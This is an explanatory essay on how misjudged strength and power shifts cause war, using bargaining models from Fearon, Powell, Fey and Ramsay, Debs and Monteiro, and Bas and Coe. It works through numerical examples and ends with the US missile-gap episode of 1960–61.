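# Private information and misjudged power shifts as causes of war

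## Why states that misjudge each other's strength may fight

Errors about power have long been used to explain war. A government may fight because it underestimates a rival's strength, or because it expects the rival to become too strong to resist later. Since the mid-1990s, many political scientists have studied such errors with the bargaining theory of war, in which a war is a failed negotiation between two states that want the same thing, such as a province or influence over a neighbour.

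Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, set this against an older way of explaining war, in which the scholar's task was to find out what the attacker wanted. Hitler wanted land, so there was a war. The trouble is that most pairs of states never fight, including some with serious quarrels. War is also a strange way to settle a quarrel. It kills people and burns money on both sides, so whatever division of the prize the fighting ends in, both would have done better to agree on that division at the start. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this the central puzzle: what stops leaders who know the costs from making the deal? (Fearon, a political scientist, came back to the subject in a 2025 essay on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.)

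### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 100 to each. A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10 whoever won. On average, war is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. A prefers any share above 50 to fighting. B prefers any split that leaves it more than 30, which means A gets less than 70. Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. These splits make up the bargaining range, which exists only because war is costly. Its width, 20, is the sum of the two sides' costs.

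In Fearon's general version, the prize is worth 1, A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs the two states cA and cB. Both states then prefer any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB to war. The costs are measured relative to the value each state places on the prize, so a state that cares little about the prize has a high cost of war even if it expects few casualties.

If A's chance rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the range moves to between 70 and 90 without shrinking. A stronger A gets more, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight. Lake and Wan count this among the main departures from older thinking.

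The argument needs three assumptions. First, there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it. Second, leaders do not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Fearon doubts that many leaders have had this preference, with Hitler a possible exception. Third, the prize is divisible. When the prize itself cannot be shared, as with a throne, states can still pay each other or trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. In 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon accepts that indivisible prizes are logically possible but finds them implausible in practice. Powell (2006) argues that they are a form of the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a deal.

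### A gamble on the rival's weakness

Now suppose that A's chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.8, but only A knows which. B makes one offer, and A either takes it or fights. A will settle for 50 if it is weak (0.6), but will take nothing below 70 if it is strong (0.8).

B has two offers worth considering. If it offers 70, A accepts whether weak or strong, and B keeps 30 for certain. If it offers 50, a weak A accepts and B keeps 50, but a strong A fights, and war is worth only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 to B. If B believes that A is strong with probability q, the expected value of offering 50 is 50(1 − q) + 10q, or 50 − 40q, which is more than 30 whenever q is below one half. If q is 0.3, for example, offering 50 is worth 38, so B makes that offer and war follows with probability 0.3.

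B takes a calculated risk of war to get better terms. If the gamble fails, B bears the whole loss. A strong A gets 70 whether it fights or accepts an offer of 70, but B gets 10 from fighting instead of the 30 it would have kept by making that offer. Higher war costs make B more cautious. If fighting cost each side 30 instead of 10, B would gamble only if the probability that A is strong were below one quarter, rather than one half.

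A strong A cannot convince B just by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same. If B believed the claim, a weak A's share would rise from 50 to 70. B can work this out, so it gives the claim no weight. Fearon calls this problem an incentive to misrepresent, and he proves a version of it in a model where the state with private information can announce anything before it receives a demand. If making an announcement does not itself harm that state, and the other state does not choose its demand at random, the demand and the risk of war are the same whatever the announcement.

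Fearon's example is July 1914. On 18 July the German secretary of state, Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it sounded just like the bluff that the German government expected.

A state's claims about its strength or resolve are more credible when it backs them with an action that a weaker or less determined state would not take. It can build weapons, mobilise troops, sign an alliance, support troops in a foreign country, or make a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. Fearon points out that mobilisation persuades largely because it creates a real danger of war, which a weak state would avoid. Mobilising can therefore start a war that it might have prevented.

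States also hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew what a decade of reform had done for their own army. But the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said the army was good, and revealing how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. Fearon acknowledged in 1995 that nobody had fully worked out the theory of concealment, and models of hidden arming came later.

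### What Fearon rejects

In much of the 1995 article, Fearon criticizes explanations of war that other scholars regarded as sufficient. One is that wars happen because of anarchy, meaning that no government above states prevents them. Fearon replies that anarchy doesn't prevent a less costly settlement either. Another is that states fight when each expects the benefits of war to exceed the costs. If A's chance of winning is 0.6, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both expect to gain from fighting, but both would gain more by splitting the prize 60–40.

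States may also fight because they miscalculate. One may misjudge whether its rival will fight, or two may disagree about who would win, which the historian Geoffrey Blainey thought was how wars usually begin. Fearon agrees that both things happen, but objects that miscalculation does not explain why two governments in danger of a ruinous mistake fail to share what they know. They fail to because they have an incentive to misrepresent it. He also corrects Blainey's logic by pointing out that two states can agree about who would win and still end up at war, if B wrongly bets that A will back down because it does not know how much A minds the cost of fighting.

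The error most directly about power is disagreement about who would win. Under mutual optimism, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, so they cannot both be right. A little mutual optimism only narrows the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10, the range disappears once the estimates add up to more than 1.2. For example, if A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5, A insists on at least 70 and B on at least 40, but there is only 100 to divide.

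Two sober governments might arrive at such numbers because national pride inflates their estimates, because war is complicated enough for competent analysts to read the same facts differently, or because each side knows things that the other does not. Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi the principle that rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. On that principle, only the last explanation fits strict rationality. Even private information does not quite explain the numbers, since a rational government knows that its rival has secrets too and should therefore trust its own estimate less.

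Fearon ends by questioning how much of history this explains. If secret military strength were often behind crises, the records should contain leaders who reason that a rival who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case. Leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight, but apparently not their view of its strength. He suggests that the limits of human reasoning may matter more than secrecy in disagreements about power. It is therefore unsafe to assume that hidden facts were the reason whenever two governments disagreed about their relative strength. He also grants that anarchy and secrecy are always present, so neither can explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not. Explaining that requires factors that vary, such as the cost of fighting or the size of a power shift.

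### The commitment problem

A power shift is a change over time in the chance that each side would win a war. In the usual account of preventive war, such a shift leads a declining state to attack before its rival grows too strong. Fearon argues that this brief account also fails to explain why war occurs. The rising state does not want a war while it is still weak, so it has good reason to offer generous terms, now and for years to come.

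A state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now not to exploit that strength, which is known as the commitment problem. Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B is 0.6 today and will be 0.8 later, so that the settlements both prefer to war give A between 50 and 70 today and between 70 and 90 later. A can promise today that it will always be content with 60, but B knows that once A is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise and no court will enforce it. A can also offer concessions now, but these are limited, and if B expects to lose enough in the future, they cannot make up for the loss. B may then choose to fight before its chances worsen.

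War can start this way even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and will be. In Fearon's account, B fears the peace it will have to accept once A has grown, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over it by dominating the oil market. A rising state can sometimes avoid such a war by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some as well, as a way of doing this.

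A preventive attack uses force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a preventive war is a war begun for that reason. Levy also limits preventive war to a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power, but notes that others extend the term to a feared loss of status or prestige. Preemption is instead motivated by the advantage of striking first.

In practice the two mechanisms mix. Fearon uses Japan's decision of 1904 to illustrate hidden strength. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, discusses the same decision and the same fifty-fifty estimate, but stresses that Japan's military position was deteriorating, which made even odds look acceptable. Both accounts can be right, because a state can be stronger than its rival believes and also expect its advantage to fade.

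### What different errors predict

A government weighing a preventive attack has to judge its rival's capability trajectory, the expected path of the rival's strength. It can be right about the rival's current strength and still be badly wrong about the trajectory. Spies can count the ships in a harbour, but that count doesn't reveal how many more the rival will later decide to build. Levy's earlier *Misperception and the Causes of War* (1983) does not count wrong expectations about the future as misperception, though it allows that they may matter a good deal.

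Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side does not. A war caused by private information should follow an offer that would have satisfied a weaker opponent. Believable disclosure should help settle the dispute, and so should fighting, since Lake and Wan note that a war that began over hidden facts can end once those facts are revealed. Such wars should also be hard to predict, because if one state cannot observe the other's strength, outside forecasters usually cannot either. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, derives this limit from the rationalist theory itself.

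When neither side knows some fact about strength, their shared ignorance need not lead to war. If A is again strong with probability 0.3, but knows no more than B about whether it is strong, both put A's chance of winning at 0.66. A war is worth 56 to A, so B offers 56 and A accepts. They avoid war even though B is as uncertain as before. Bas and Schub (2016) similarly argue in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset* that states on average become more prudent as the outcome of a war becomes less certain.

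This peace is fragile because A has a reason to learn its own strength. Suppose A could run a secret weapons test before B offers it 56. Three times in ten, the test would show that A is strong, and A would reject the offer for a war worth 70. The test is therefore worth 0.3 × 14, or 4.2, to A, provided that B suspects nothing. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models this temptation. When learning costs too much, neither side learns anything and peace holds. The risk of war is highest when learning is moderately expensive, because the state making the offer cannot tell whether its rival has learned its own strength. Shared ignorance is also safe only while both sides estimate the unknown strength in the same way. If each side assumes what it hopes is true, the result is mutual optimism.

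Jervis uses "misperception" broadly, for wrong inferences, miscalculated consequences and misjudged reactions. Separating it from the effects of secrecy requires a narrower definition: a belief about a rival that is wrong because of bias or faulty inference, and not only because the rival hides the facts. By this standard, B was merely unlucky when it put the chance of a strong A at 0.3 and then met one. Jervis likewise argues that one failure does not refute a statesman who called something nine-tenths likely. He adds that only a war can establish the true military balance, which leaves historians little to check peacetime estimates against. If states misperceive in this narrower sense, their errors should persist even after contrary evidence appears. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list "belief perseverance", the slowness of states to absorb new realities, among the psychological causes.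 If that is the problem, inspections and open archives will help less than they would against secrecy.

It also matters in which direction a government errs, and about what.

| The error about a rival | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Underestimating its strength today | Offers too little, or refuses fair demands; war more likely |
| Overestimating its strength today | Concedes too much, or arms; war less likely for the moment |
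| Overestimating its trajectory | Sees a power shift that is not coming; preventive attack more tempting |
| Underestimating its trajectory | Lets the chance of prevention pass; faces worse terms later |

Overestimating a rival's current strength can therefore discourage an attack, while overestimating its future strength can encourage one if the rival still looks weak. This difference bears on the missile gap, the lead in long-range missiles that many Americans wrongly credited to the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Jervis thinks the most dangerous combination is confidence about winning a war now and pessimism about diplomacy and the future military balance. The two judgments are logically independent, but he suspects that they are linked in leaders' minds. A government that dreads the future may exaggerate its chances of winning now, because otherwise it would have to admit that it has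 no way out.

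## What formal models show about hidden strength and hidden growth

Fearon doubted that two rational governments could both go to war expecting to win, because each should learn something from the other's confidence. This puts him at odds with Blainey, who thought a crisis ends in war when the two sides have "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power".

In this form, the argument doesn't explain how confident beliefs lead to war. Formal modelers fill that gap by specifying what each government knows, what it can do and in what order, and then working out what a rational government would choose. Political scientists have reached opposite conclusions about mutual optimism because they differed on one of these assumptions.

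### Can two rational governments both expect to win?

*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) illustrates the case against Blainey with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1, the other loses 1, a tie pays nothing, and each player pays a fee of less than one sixth. If either declines, nobody pays anything.

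Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Three of Bob's possible numbers would lose to hers and only two would beat it, so playing seems to be worth one sixth, minus the fee. But Bob reasons the same way and will not play with less than a 4. Alice's 4 can at best tie against a 4, 5 or 6, so she should decline, and so should Bob if he has a 4. With only 5s and 6s left, a 5 can at best tie, so players with 5s decline too. Two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so nobody plays, whatever the rolls.

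In Fey and Ramsay's main theorem, the two sides have secret reports about the quality of troops or the reliability of allies instead of the dice. The proof averages over all the situations in which war would break out, with the prize worth 1. On average, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do the shares they would get from a settlement. If both prefer war, each side's average chance of winning must be at least its average share plus its cost of fighting. Adding the two sides together makes 1 at least as large as 1 plus the costs of war, which is impossible.

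The theorem assumes that the two governments share the same beliefs before their secret reports arrive, that both know when war is about to start, and that either can stop it by choosing to negotiate. The result holds even if leaders reason imperfectly, for example by ignoring unwelcome news or failing to notice that an expected warning never came. It can fail if the governments started out with different beliefs that no difference in information explains. If Fey and Ramsay are right, wars of mutual optimism come from misperception and cannot come from secrecy alone.

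In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar reply that the standard bargaining model already contains such wars. In the earlier example of B's gamble, war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic, meaning that B is confident enough to offer 50 and A is strong enough to refuse it.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this answer. Once A refuses 50, B knows that A is strong. B would then rather concede 70 and keep 30 than fight a war worth 10 to it, so only A is optimistic when the war begins. They argue that B ends up at war only because it cannot make another offer in the model.

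One of Slantchev and Tarar's two answers is that a refusal may not end B's optimism. Suppose war costs each side 10 and A's chance of winning is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. B initially puts the probability that A is the strongest type at 0.3 and the middle type at one third. B starts with the lowest offer. If A refuses, B raises its estimate that A is the strongest type to 0.47, but B would make the most generous offer only if that estimate were above 0.56. B would instead use the hot line to make another offer that the strongest type would refuse.

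Slantchev and Tarar's other answer concerns the hot line itself. They build a model in which B can reopen talks after every refusal and A cannot fight unless B lets the refusal stand. B then has no reason to concede anything, so the status quo lasts forever even though A would do better by fighting. They call this result "substantively silly" and find the same flaw in Fey and Ramsay's theorem. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a prize of 100, each would lose 25 by fighting, and the proposed settlement gives one side 80 and the other 20. The side offered 20 would rather fight, because war is worth 25 to it. Under Fey and Ramsay's rules it can't, because the other side can prevent war by choosing negotiation.

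The models differ on whether a state that does not want a war can prevent one on its own, without offering terms that its rival prefers to fighting. Fey and Ramsay assume that it can, and say they do so to isolate mutual optimism from every other cause of war, not to describe all crises. The assumption fits a bet, which anyone can decline, but a state can't decline to be attacked. A player with a bad roll also has good reason to decline a bet, so agreeing to play is credible evidence of a good roll. In a crisis, a weak state gains by looking ready to fight, so apparent readiness is much weaker evidence of strength.

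Slantchev and Tarar have the stronger argument about preventive attacks, which one side can launch by itself. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) conclude that where either side can start a war, war can occur without mutual optimism and mutual optimism can occur without war. Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether to judge B's optimism when it makes the risky offer or after A has refused it. Either way, the dice game still shows that a rival's willingness to fight is some evidence of its strength, and that a government that learns nothing from it is making a mistake.

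### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

The results of these models depend heavily on who can make an offer and when, which is a weakness because real crises have no fixed rules. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay therefore look for results that hold under any procedure, including mediation, arbitration and endless counteroffers. They assume only that a state can always reject a settlement and use force if it expects to do better by fighting.

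They use the revelation principle from economics. Any procedure has the same outcome as a simpler one in which each state reports its secret and does best by being honest. So if no honest-reporting procedure can guarantee peace, no other procedure can either.

Whether states can avoid war depends on what they are hiding. If both know the chances of victory and only the costs of fighting are secret, there is always a bargaining procedure that avoids war. For example, when A's chance of winning is 0.6, an arbitrator can propose a 60–40 split in A's favour, and neither side gains by fighting, whatever its costs. Fey and Ramsay put British policy towards Germany in the 1930s in this category, since the British government knew a fair amount about German armaments but not how far Hitler would go.

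Hidden strength is harder to deal with. Under any procedure that guarantees peace, a weak A must do as well as a strong A, or it would imitate the strong one. Every type of A must therefore receive what the strongest type would demand, and the same is true of B. Whether both demands can be met depends on how destructive war would be.

In the earlier example, whether any procedure can rule out war depends on how much war costs. A is strong with probability 0.3, so its average chance of winning is 0.66. If war costs each side 10, a strong A needs 70 and B expects 0.34 × 100 − 10 = 24 from fighting, so a fixed split of 70–30 satisfies everyone. War broke out in that example because B was free to gamble on a lower offer, and an arbitrator could have prevented it. If war costs each side only 5, a strong A needs 75 and B needs 29, which adds up to 104 when there is only 100 to divide. No procedure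 can then rule out war, unless an outsider who wants peace adds the missing 4.

The less damage a war would do, the less diplomacy can do about hidden strength. Fey and Ramsay's example of hidden strength is the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

### Growth that everyone can see

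Models in which hidden facts are the only cause of war imply that if B knew exactly how strong A was, it would always concede enough to satisfy A, however much that took, because fighting would leave B worse off. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks this leads to bizarre readings of some cases. He also doubts that hidden strength explains long wars, because after five years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least that long. Powell therefore asks when two states that know everything about each other would still fight.

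A declining state, D, and a rising state, R, divide a prize worth 1 every year. In any year, either can go to war, which destroys part of the value but secures an expected share of all future prizes. Fighting now gives D an expected value of d and R an expected value of r. If R waits until next year to fight, it can expect a larger amount, r′. The prizes are worth V in total, and both states value next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's.

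To keep D from fighting now, R must give it at least d. The most R can hand over at once is the whole of this year's prize, which is 1. As for later years, D can count on no more than V − r′, since R will never settle for less than it could get by fighting, and any promise to do so would be empty. D therefore fights if

d > 1 + δ(V − r′).

The total V is this year's prize plus the discounted value of the rest, so V = 1 + δV. Putting that in, and subtracting r from both sides, gives Powell's condition:

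δr′ − r > V − (r + d).

The left side is how much R's power grows in a year, and the right side is what the two states would save by not fighting. If the growth is larger than the saving, R cannot credibly offer enough to prevent war. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, had already derived a similar condition for a wider class of conflicts, including revolutions and civil wars.

Suppose the yearly prize is 100, war destroys a tenth of its value, and D's chance of winning is 0.6 this year and 0.4 from next year on. Fighting now gives D an average of 0.6 × 90 = 54 a year. From next year R could secure 54 a year by fighting, so D could expect at most 46. R can offer D the full 100 in the first year, which is 46 more than D would get from war. But D then gets 8 less than war would have given it in every later year, and after six of those years it is worse off overall. D therefore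 fights unless it values next year's gains at less than about 85% of this year's.

If D's chance fell only to 0.55, R could secure 40.5 a year, D could keep up to 59.5, and there would be no reason to fight. In this example, very patient states have a reason to fight only if D's chance falls by more than about 0.11. The speed of the shift matters as well as its size, because a slower shift gives R more years to compensate D before R gains its new strength.

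Powell shows that the same condition covers other situations in which states cannot bind themselves. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden power shift. Some concessions also shift power. Ceding the Golan Heights, for example, would help the recipient in a later war. Powell adds that expense can be a reason for fighting, separate from secrecy or broken promises. If a state would have to maintain a large army forever to deter a rival, a war to remove the threat can look cheaper.

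Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that this account is incomplete because it does not meet Blainey's requirement that a theory of war also explain how peace returns. Powell's condition explains why D attacks, but not why fighting for a while should make R's promises more believable.

### Growth that a state can hide

Powell's calculation treats R's growth as something R cannot control, which may be a fair description of an economy or a population. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid power shifts come from military investment, which a government chooses. If a rival can see that investment, the threat of preventive war deters the government from making it, and peace prevails. When the rival can't see it, the government may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Because the rival knows this, it may strike without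 conclusive evidence that the government is arming.

The following simplified example is for illustration and is not Debs and Monteiro's own model. D and R divide a prize of 100 today and another 100 tomorrow. D would win a war today with probability 0.6, war costs each side 10, and a war today settles who gets both prizes. War today is therefore worth 0.6 × 200 − 10 = 110 to D and 0.4 × 200 − 10 = 70 to R. If D does not strike, it proposes how to divide today's prize, and R fights if it rejects the proposal. Tomorrow R makes the proposal. Before D decides whether to strike, R can secretly start to arm. The weapons will be ready only tomorrow, when D will discover them and D's chance of winning will be 0.1.

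Tomorrow, R will offer D just enough to prevent a war. If R has not armed, war is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to D, so D gets 50 and R keeps 50. If R has armed, war is worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to D, so D gets nothing and R keeps 100.

An R that is not arming could get 70 by fighting and expects 50 tomorrow, so it needs at least 20 today to accept D's offer. An R that is arming expects 100 tomorrow and would accept any offer today. If D offers 20, it keeps 80 today. D's total is then 80 + 50 = 130 if R is not arming and 80 + 0 = 80 if R is arming. If the probability that R is arming is m, the offer is worth 130(1 − m) + 80m, or 130 − 50m, to D on average.

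A lower offer would not help D. An R that is arming would accept it, leaving D with at most 100, and an R that is not arming would fight, so D would do at least as well by striking first. D therefore strikes if 110 is more than 130 − 50m, that is, if m is above 0.4.

If D could see what R was doing, there would be no war. D would strike if R armed, because war is worth 110 to D and peace with an armed R is worth 80. D would leave an unarmed R alone, because that peace is worth 130. R would therefore not arm, and D and R would end up with 130 and 70. But if the same fall to 0.1 comes from growth that R cannot stop, D fights. The most D can get from peace is then all of today's prize and none of tomorrow's, which is worth 100, less than the 110 from war. The power shift is equally large and equally visible in both cases, but D's threat to strike can prevent it only when R has a choice.

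In the next case, arming is again secret and costs R 20. If R does not arm, it gets 70 whatever D does, either from war or from 20 today and 50 tomorrow. If R arms and D does not strike, R gets 20 + 100 − 20 = 100. If R arms and D strikes, the weapons come too late and R gets 70 − 20 = 50.

R cannot be certain to arm, because D would then be certain to strike and R would have wasted 20. R also cannot be certain not to arm, because D would then offer peace and R could gain 30 by arming after all. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can gain by changing alone, both sides act unpredictably. R will vary its behaviour only if arming is worth 70 on average, the same as not arming. If D strikes with probability s, that requires 50s + 100(1 − s) = 70, so s is 0.6. D will vary its behaviour only if striking and offering peace are equally good, so m is 0.4. Over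 many such encounters, the results would be as follows.

| | R is arming (40%) | R is not arming (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| D strikes (60%) | 24% of cases: D gets 110, R gets 50 | 36% of cases: D gets 110, R gets 70 |
| D offers 20 (40%) | 16% of cases: D gets 80, R gets 100 | 24% of cases: D gets 130, R gets 70 |

D cannot tell whether the other state is arming when it decides, so it strikes equally often in both columns. Every 100 encounters produce 60 wars, and in 36 of them (60%) D attacks a state that was not arming.

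D makes no error of judgement in any of those 36 cases. It correctly puts the probability that R is arming at 0.4, and it strikes knowing that R is more likely than not to be innocent. An attacker that finds no weapons afterwards may have misread the evidence, but the absence of weapons does not prove that it did. Debs and Monteiro apply this logic to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Secrecy does not benefit R in this example. R's average payoff is 70, the same as if everything were visible, while D's falls from 130 to 110. An unarmed R also gets 70 whether D strikes or not, so it has no reason to pay for inspections that would prove it is unarmed, and D would have to pay for them. This result depends on D making today's offer and taking all the gains from peace. An R with more bargaining power would have more to lose from suspicion.

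Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming. Reducing the losses from war has a similar effect in the example. If each side loses 5 instead of 10 by fighting, D is willing to strike once m exceeds 0.2. In equilibrium, R arms only 20% of the time, but D still strikes 60% of the time, and 80% of the wars hit an unarmed state. A state that is good at preventive war deters most of its rivals from arming, so a larger share of those it attacks are not arming.

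Better intelligence reduces the risk of war, though not in a simple way. In an example with the original costs, D's spies discover half of all secret arming and never report a programme that does not exist, and D strikes whenever they find one. If R arms, it gets 50 if caught and 50s + 100(1 − s) if not, where s is now the probability that D strikes after its spies find nothing. R's average payoff from arming is 70 when s is 0.2. After the spies find nothing, D is indifferent between striking and not striking only if there is still a 0.4 chance that R is arming, which requires R to arm about 57% of the time.

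Wars then fall from 60% of encounters to about 43%, and only a fifth of them are against an unarmed state. But R arms more often, because it knows that D is less wary when the spies find nothing. Once the spies can find more than 60% of programmes, R no longer gains from arming and the wars stop.

### Watching a rival for years

Governments revise their estimates of a rival's weapons programme as new evidence comes in. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model a state that invests in nuclear weapons while another imperfectly observes its efforts and progress. If the two have no deal to stop the programme, the observer waits and attacks only when success seems imminent. Waiting can avoid a costly and unnecessary attack, but it makes the decision to attack depend heavily on estimates of how close the rival is to getting the weapons.

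The outcome depends on luck, both in how early the programme advances and in whether the observer discovers this in time. Sometimes the rival gets the bomb by surprise, sometimes suspected progress sets off a crisis, and sometimes the observer may attack a programme that was not close to success. Bas and Coe prove that once the rival has the weapons, the observer offers terms that reflect the new balance and the rival accepts, so the danger of war lies entirely in the period before then. When the observer attacks, it does so to avoid having to offer those terms.

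According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, Bas and Coe conclude that measures against proliferation, such as better intelligence, sabotage or missile defence, may discourage one potential proliferator but encourage another, so each policy should be judged separately for each state.

In related work, Bas and Coe find that two states can agree to stop a programme only if they would otherwise come into costly conflict over it. They are most likely to agree when the programme is rudimentary or the observer believes it is close to success. A late deal is more generous because the state running the programme has more to give up. The threat behind a late deal is immediate attack instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and continue its programme.

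In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) apply similar reasoning to any new military technology. If one side already has it, war is more likely when its spread to the other side would cause a large, likely and lasting shift in power. If neither side has it, war is more likely when one is better placed to get it. By this account, a technology that will spread quickly to everyone is less worth fighting over, even if it is powerful.

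### When learning brings war closer

In the models of hidden strength, learning about a rival helps prevent or end war. When power is also shifting, learning can instead make war more likely. Powell's example is the approach of war in 1939. Britain and France had made larger and larger concessions to Germany, partly to find out whether any concession would satisfy Hitler. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly sure that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy, and it was readier to fight than it had been a year earlier. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted land in the East.

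Scott Wolford, Dan Reiter and Clifford Carrubba (2011), in *Information, Commitment, and War*, modeled a state that is unsure about its opponent and also fears that the opponent will grow stronger. The state may learn from the fighting that its opponent will become unacceptably strong, and so fight on or even demand more than it did at the start. Before a war, intelligence that settles a debate about a rival's future strength can likewise make an attack more attractive, if it shows that the rival will soon be much stronger and threats cannot prevent this.

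None of these models shows how often its conditions hold. In the hidden-arming example, R never arms if weapons cost it more than 50. D never strikes if the weapons would cut D's chance of winning only from 0.6 to 0.5. The example produces war in six encounters out of ten because its invented values for the cost and effect of weapons fall between those cases. D can work out that R arms 40% of the time because it knows both values, but real governments do not know them precisely. At 40%, D is indifferent between striking and waiting, so if it overestimates the probability even slightly, it always strikes.

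## What the false gaps led to

In the 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, first in long-range bombers (the "bomber gap") and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs (the "missile gap"). Each was a false gap, a lead credited to a rival that did not have it. As late as 1960 American intelligence agencies expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers by the middle of 1961. The Soviet Union had four ICBMs that year. The two countries never fought, but the mistake still had consequences. The United States built a large missile force, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, tried to exploit his supposed lead until Washington revealed in October 1961 that it did not exist. A year later he had missiles in Cuba. Some of the causal links between these events are weak.

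### Missiles ordered after the gap disappeared

John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. A few weeks after he took office, his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that any gap favoured the United States. Reeves writes in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy knew this too, but Kennedy told a press conference on 8 February 1961 that it was too early to judge. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, recalled in an interview with WGBH that he and McNamara had reached their conclusion about the gap in February or March. According to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), the intelligence agencies sharply cut the official estimate only in the middle of the year, and by September it stood at 10 to 25 Soviet launchers.

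Over the same months, the planned American force kept growing. Its two main parts were Polaris missiles, carried on submarines, and Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force planned to keep mostly in underground silos.

| Date | American view of the Soviet ICBM force | American plans |
|---|---|---|
| January 1961, Eisenhower's last budget | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 | 19 Polaris submarines; three more Minuteman squadrons, on railway cars |
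| March 1961 | Official estimate not yet revised; McNamara and Gilpatric no longer believe in a gap | 29 Polaris submarines; three squadrons of 50 Minutemen in fixed sites instead of the mobile ones; double the Minuteman production capacity |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers | 1,000 Minutemen and 656 Polaris missiles by mid-1967 |

The March changes come from Kennedy's *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (1961), and the September totals come from *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*.

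Some of this buildup was already planned. Time reported that Eisenhower's schedule would also have put 29 Polaris submarines in the water, but in 1967 instead of 1964, so Kennedy was partly buying the same submarines sooner. In a budget review published by the Office of the Historian, McNamara proposed adding about $2 billion to a defence budget of nearly $42 billion. He justified the increase by the weakness of America's own forces. The bombers were kept at about 60 bases, and only a third of the planes were ready to take off at 15 minutes' notice. He argued that deterrence depended on what would survive a surprise attack and hardly at all on who had more missiles beforehand.

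That argument held even without a missile gap, but only if the Soviet force was large enough to destroy the bases. Four missiles could not do that, so the danger was in what the Soviet Union might build next.

Satellites and spy planes had corrected the American picture of current Soviet strength, but the Americans still had to guess how it would change. In his September memorandum, McNamara put the current Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers, somewhat above the agencies' figure, and noted that the Soviet build-up did not look like a crash programme. But the size of the force in the mid-1960s depended on decisions that Moscow might not yet have made. For 1967 he listed between 1,350 and 2,200 targets in the Soviet Union, including 400 to 1,100 hardened ICBM sites, although he had no evidence that the Soviets were hardening their missiles at all.

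McNamara also told Kennedy that the United States would notice a larger Soviet programme in time to respond, since it could produce more Minutemen in about 26 months. On that reasoning, he could have ordered fewer than 1,000 and waited, even with the guess. Politics probably made waiting difficult. At the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali said that Kennedy had asked McNamara why they had to buy so many. The answer, by Naftali's account, was that nobody wanted to risk a new Soviet programme that would leave the United States behind four years later. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen, so McNamara's figure was also a way of holding the number down.

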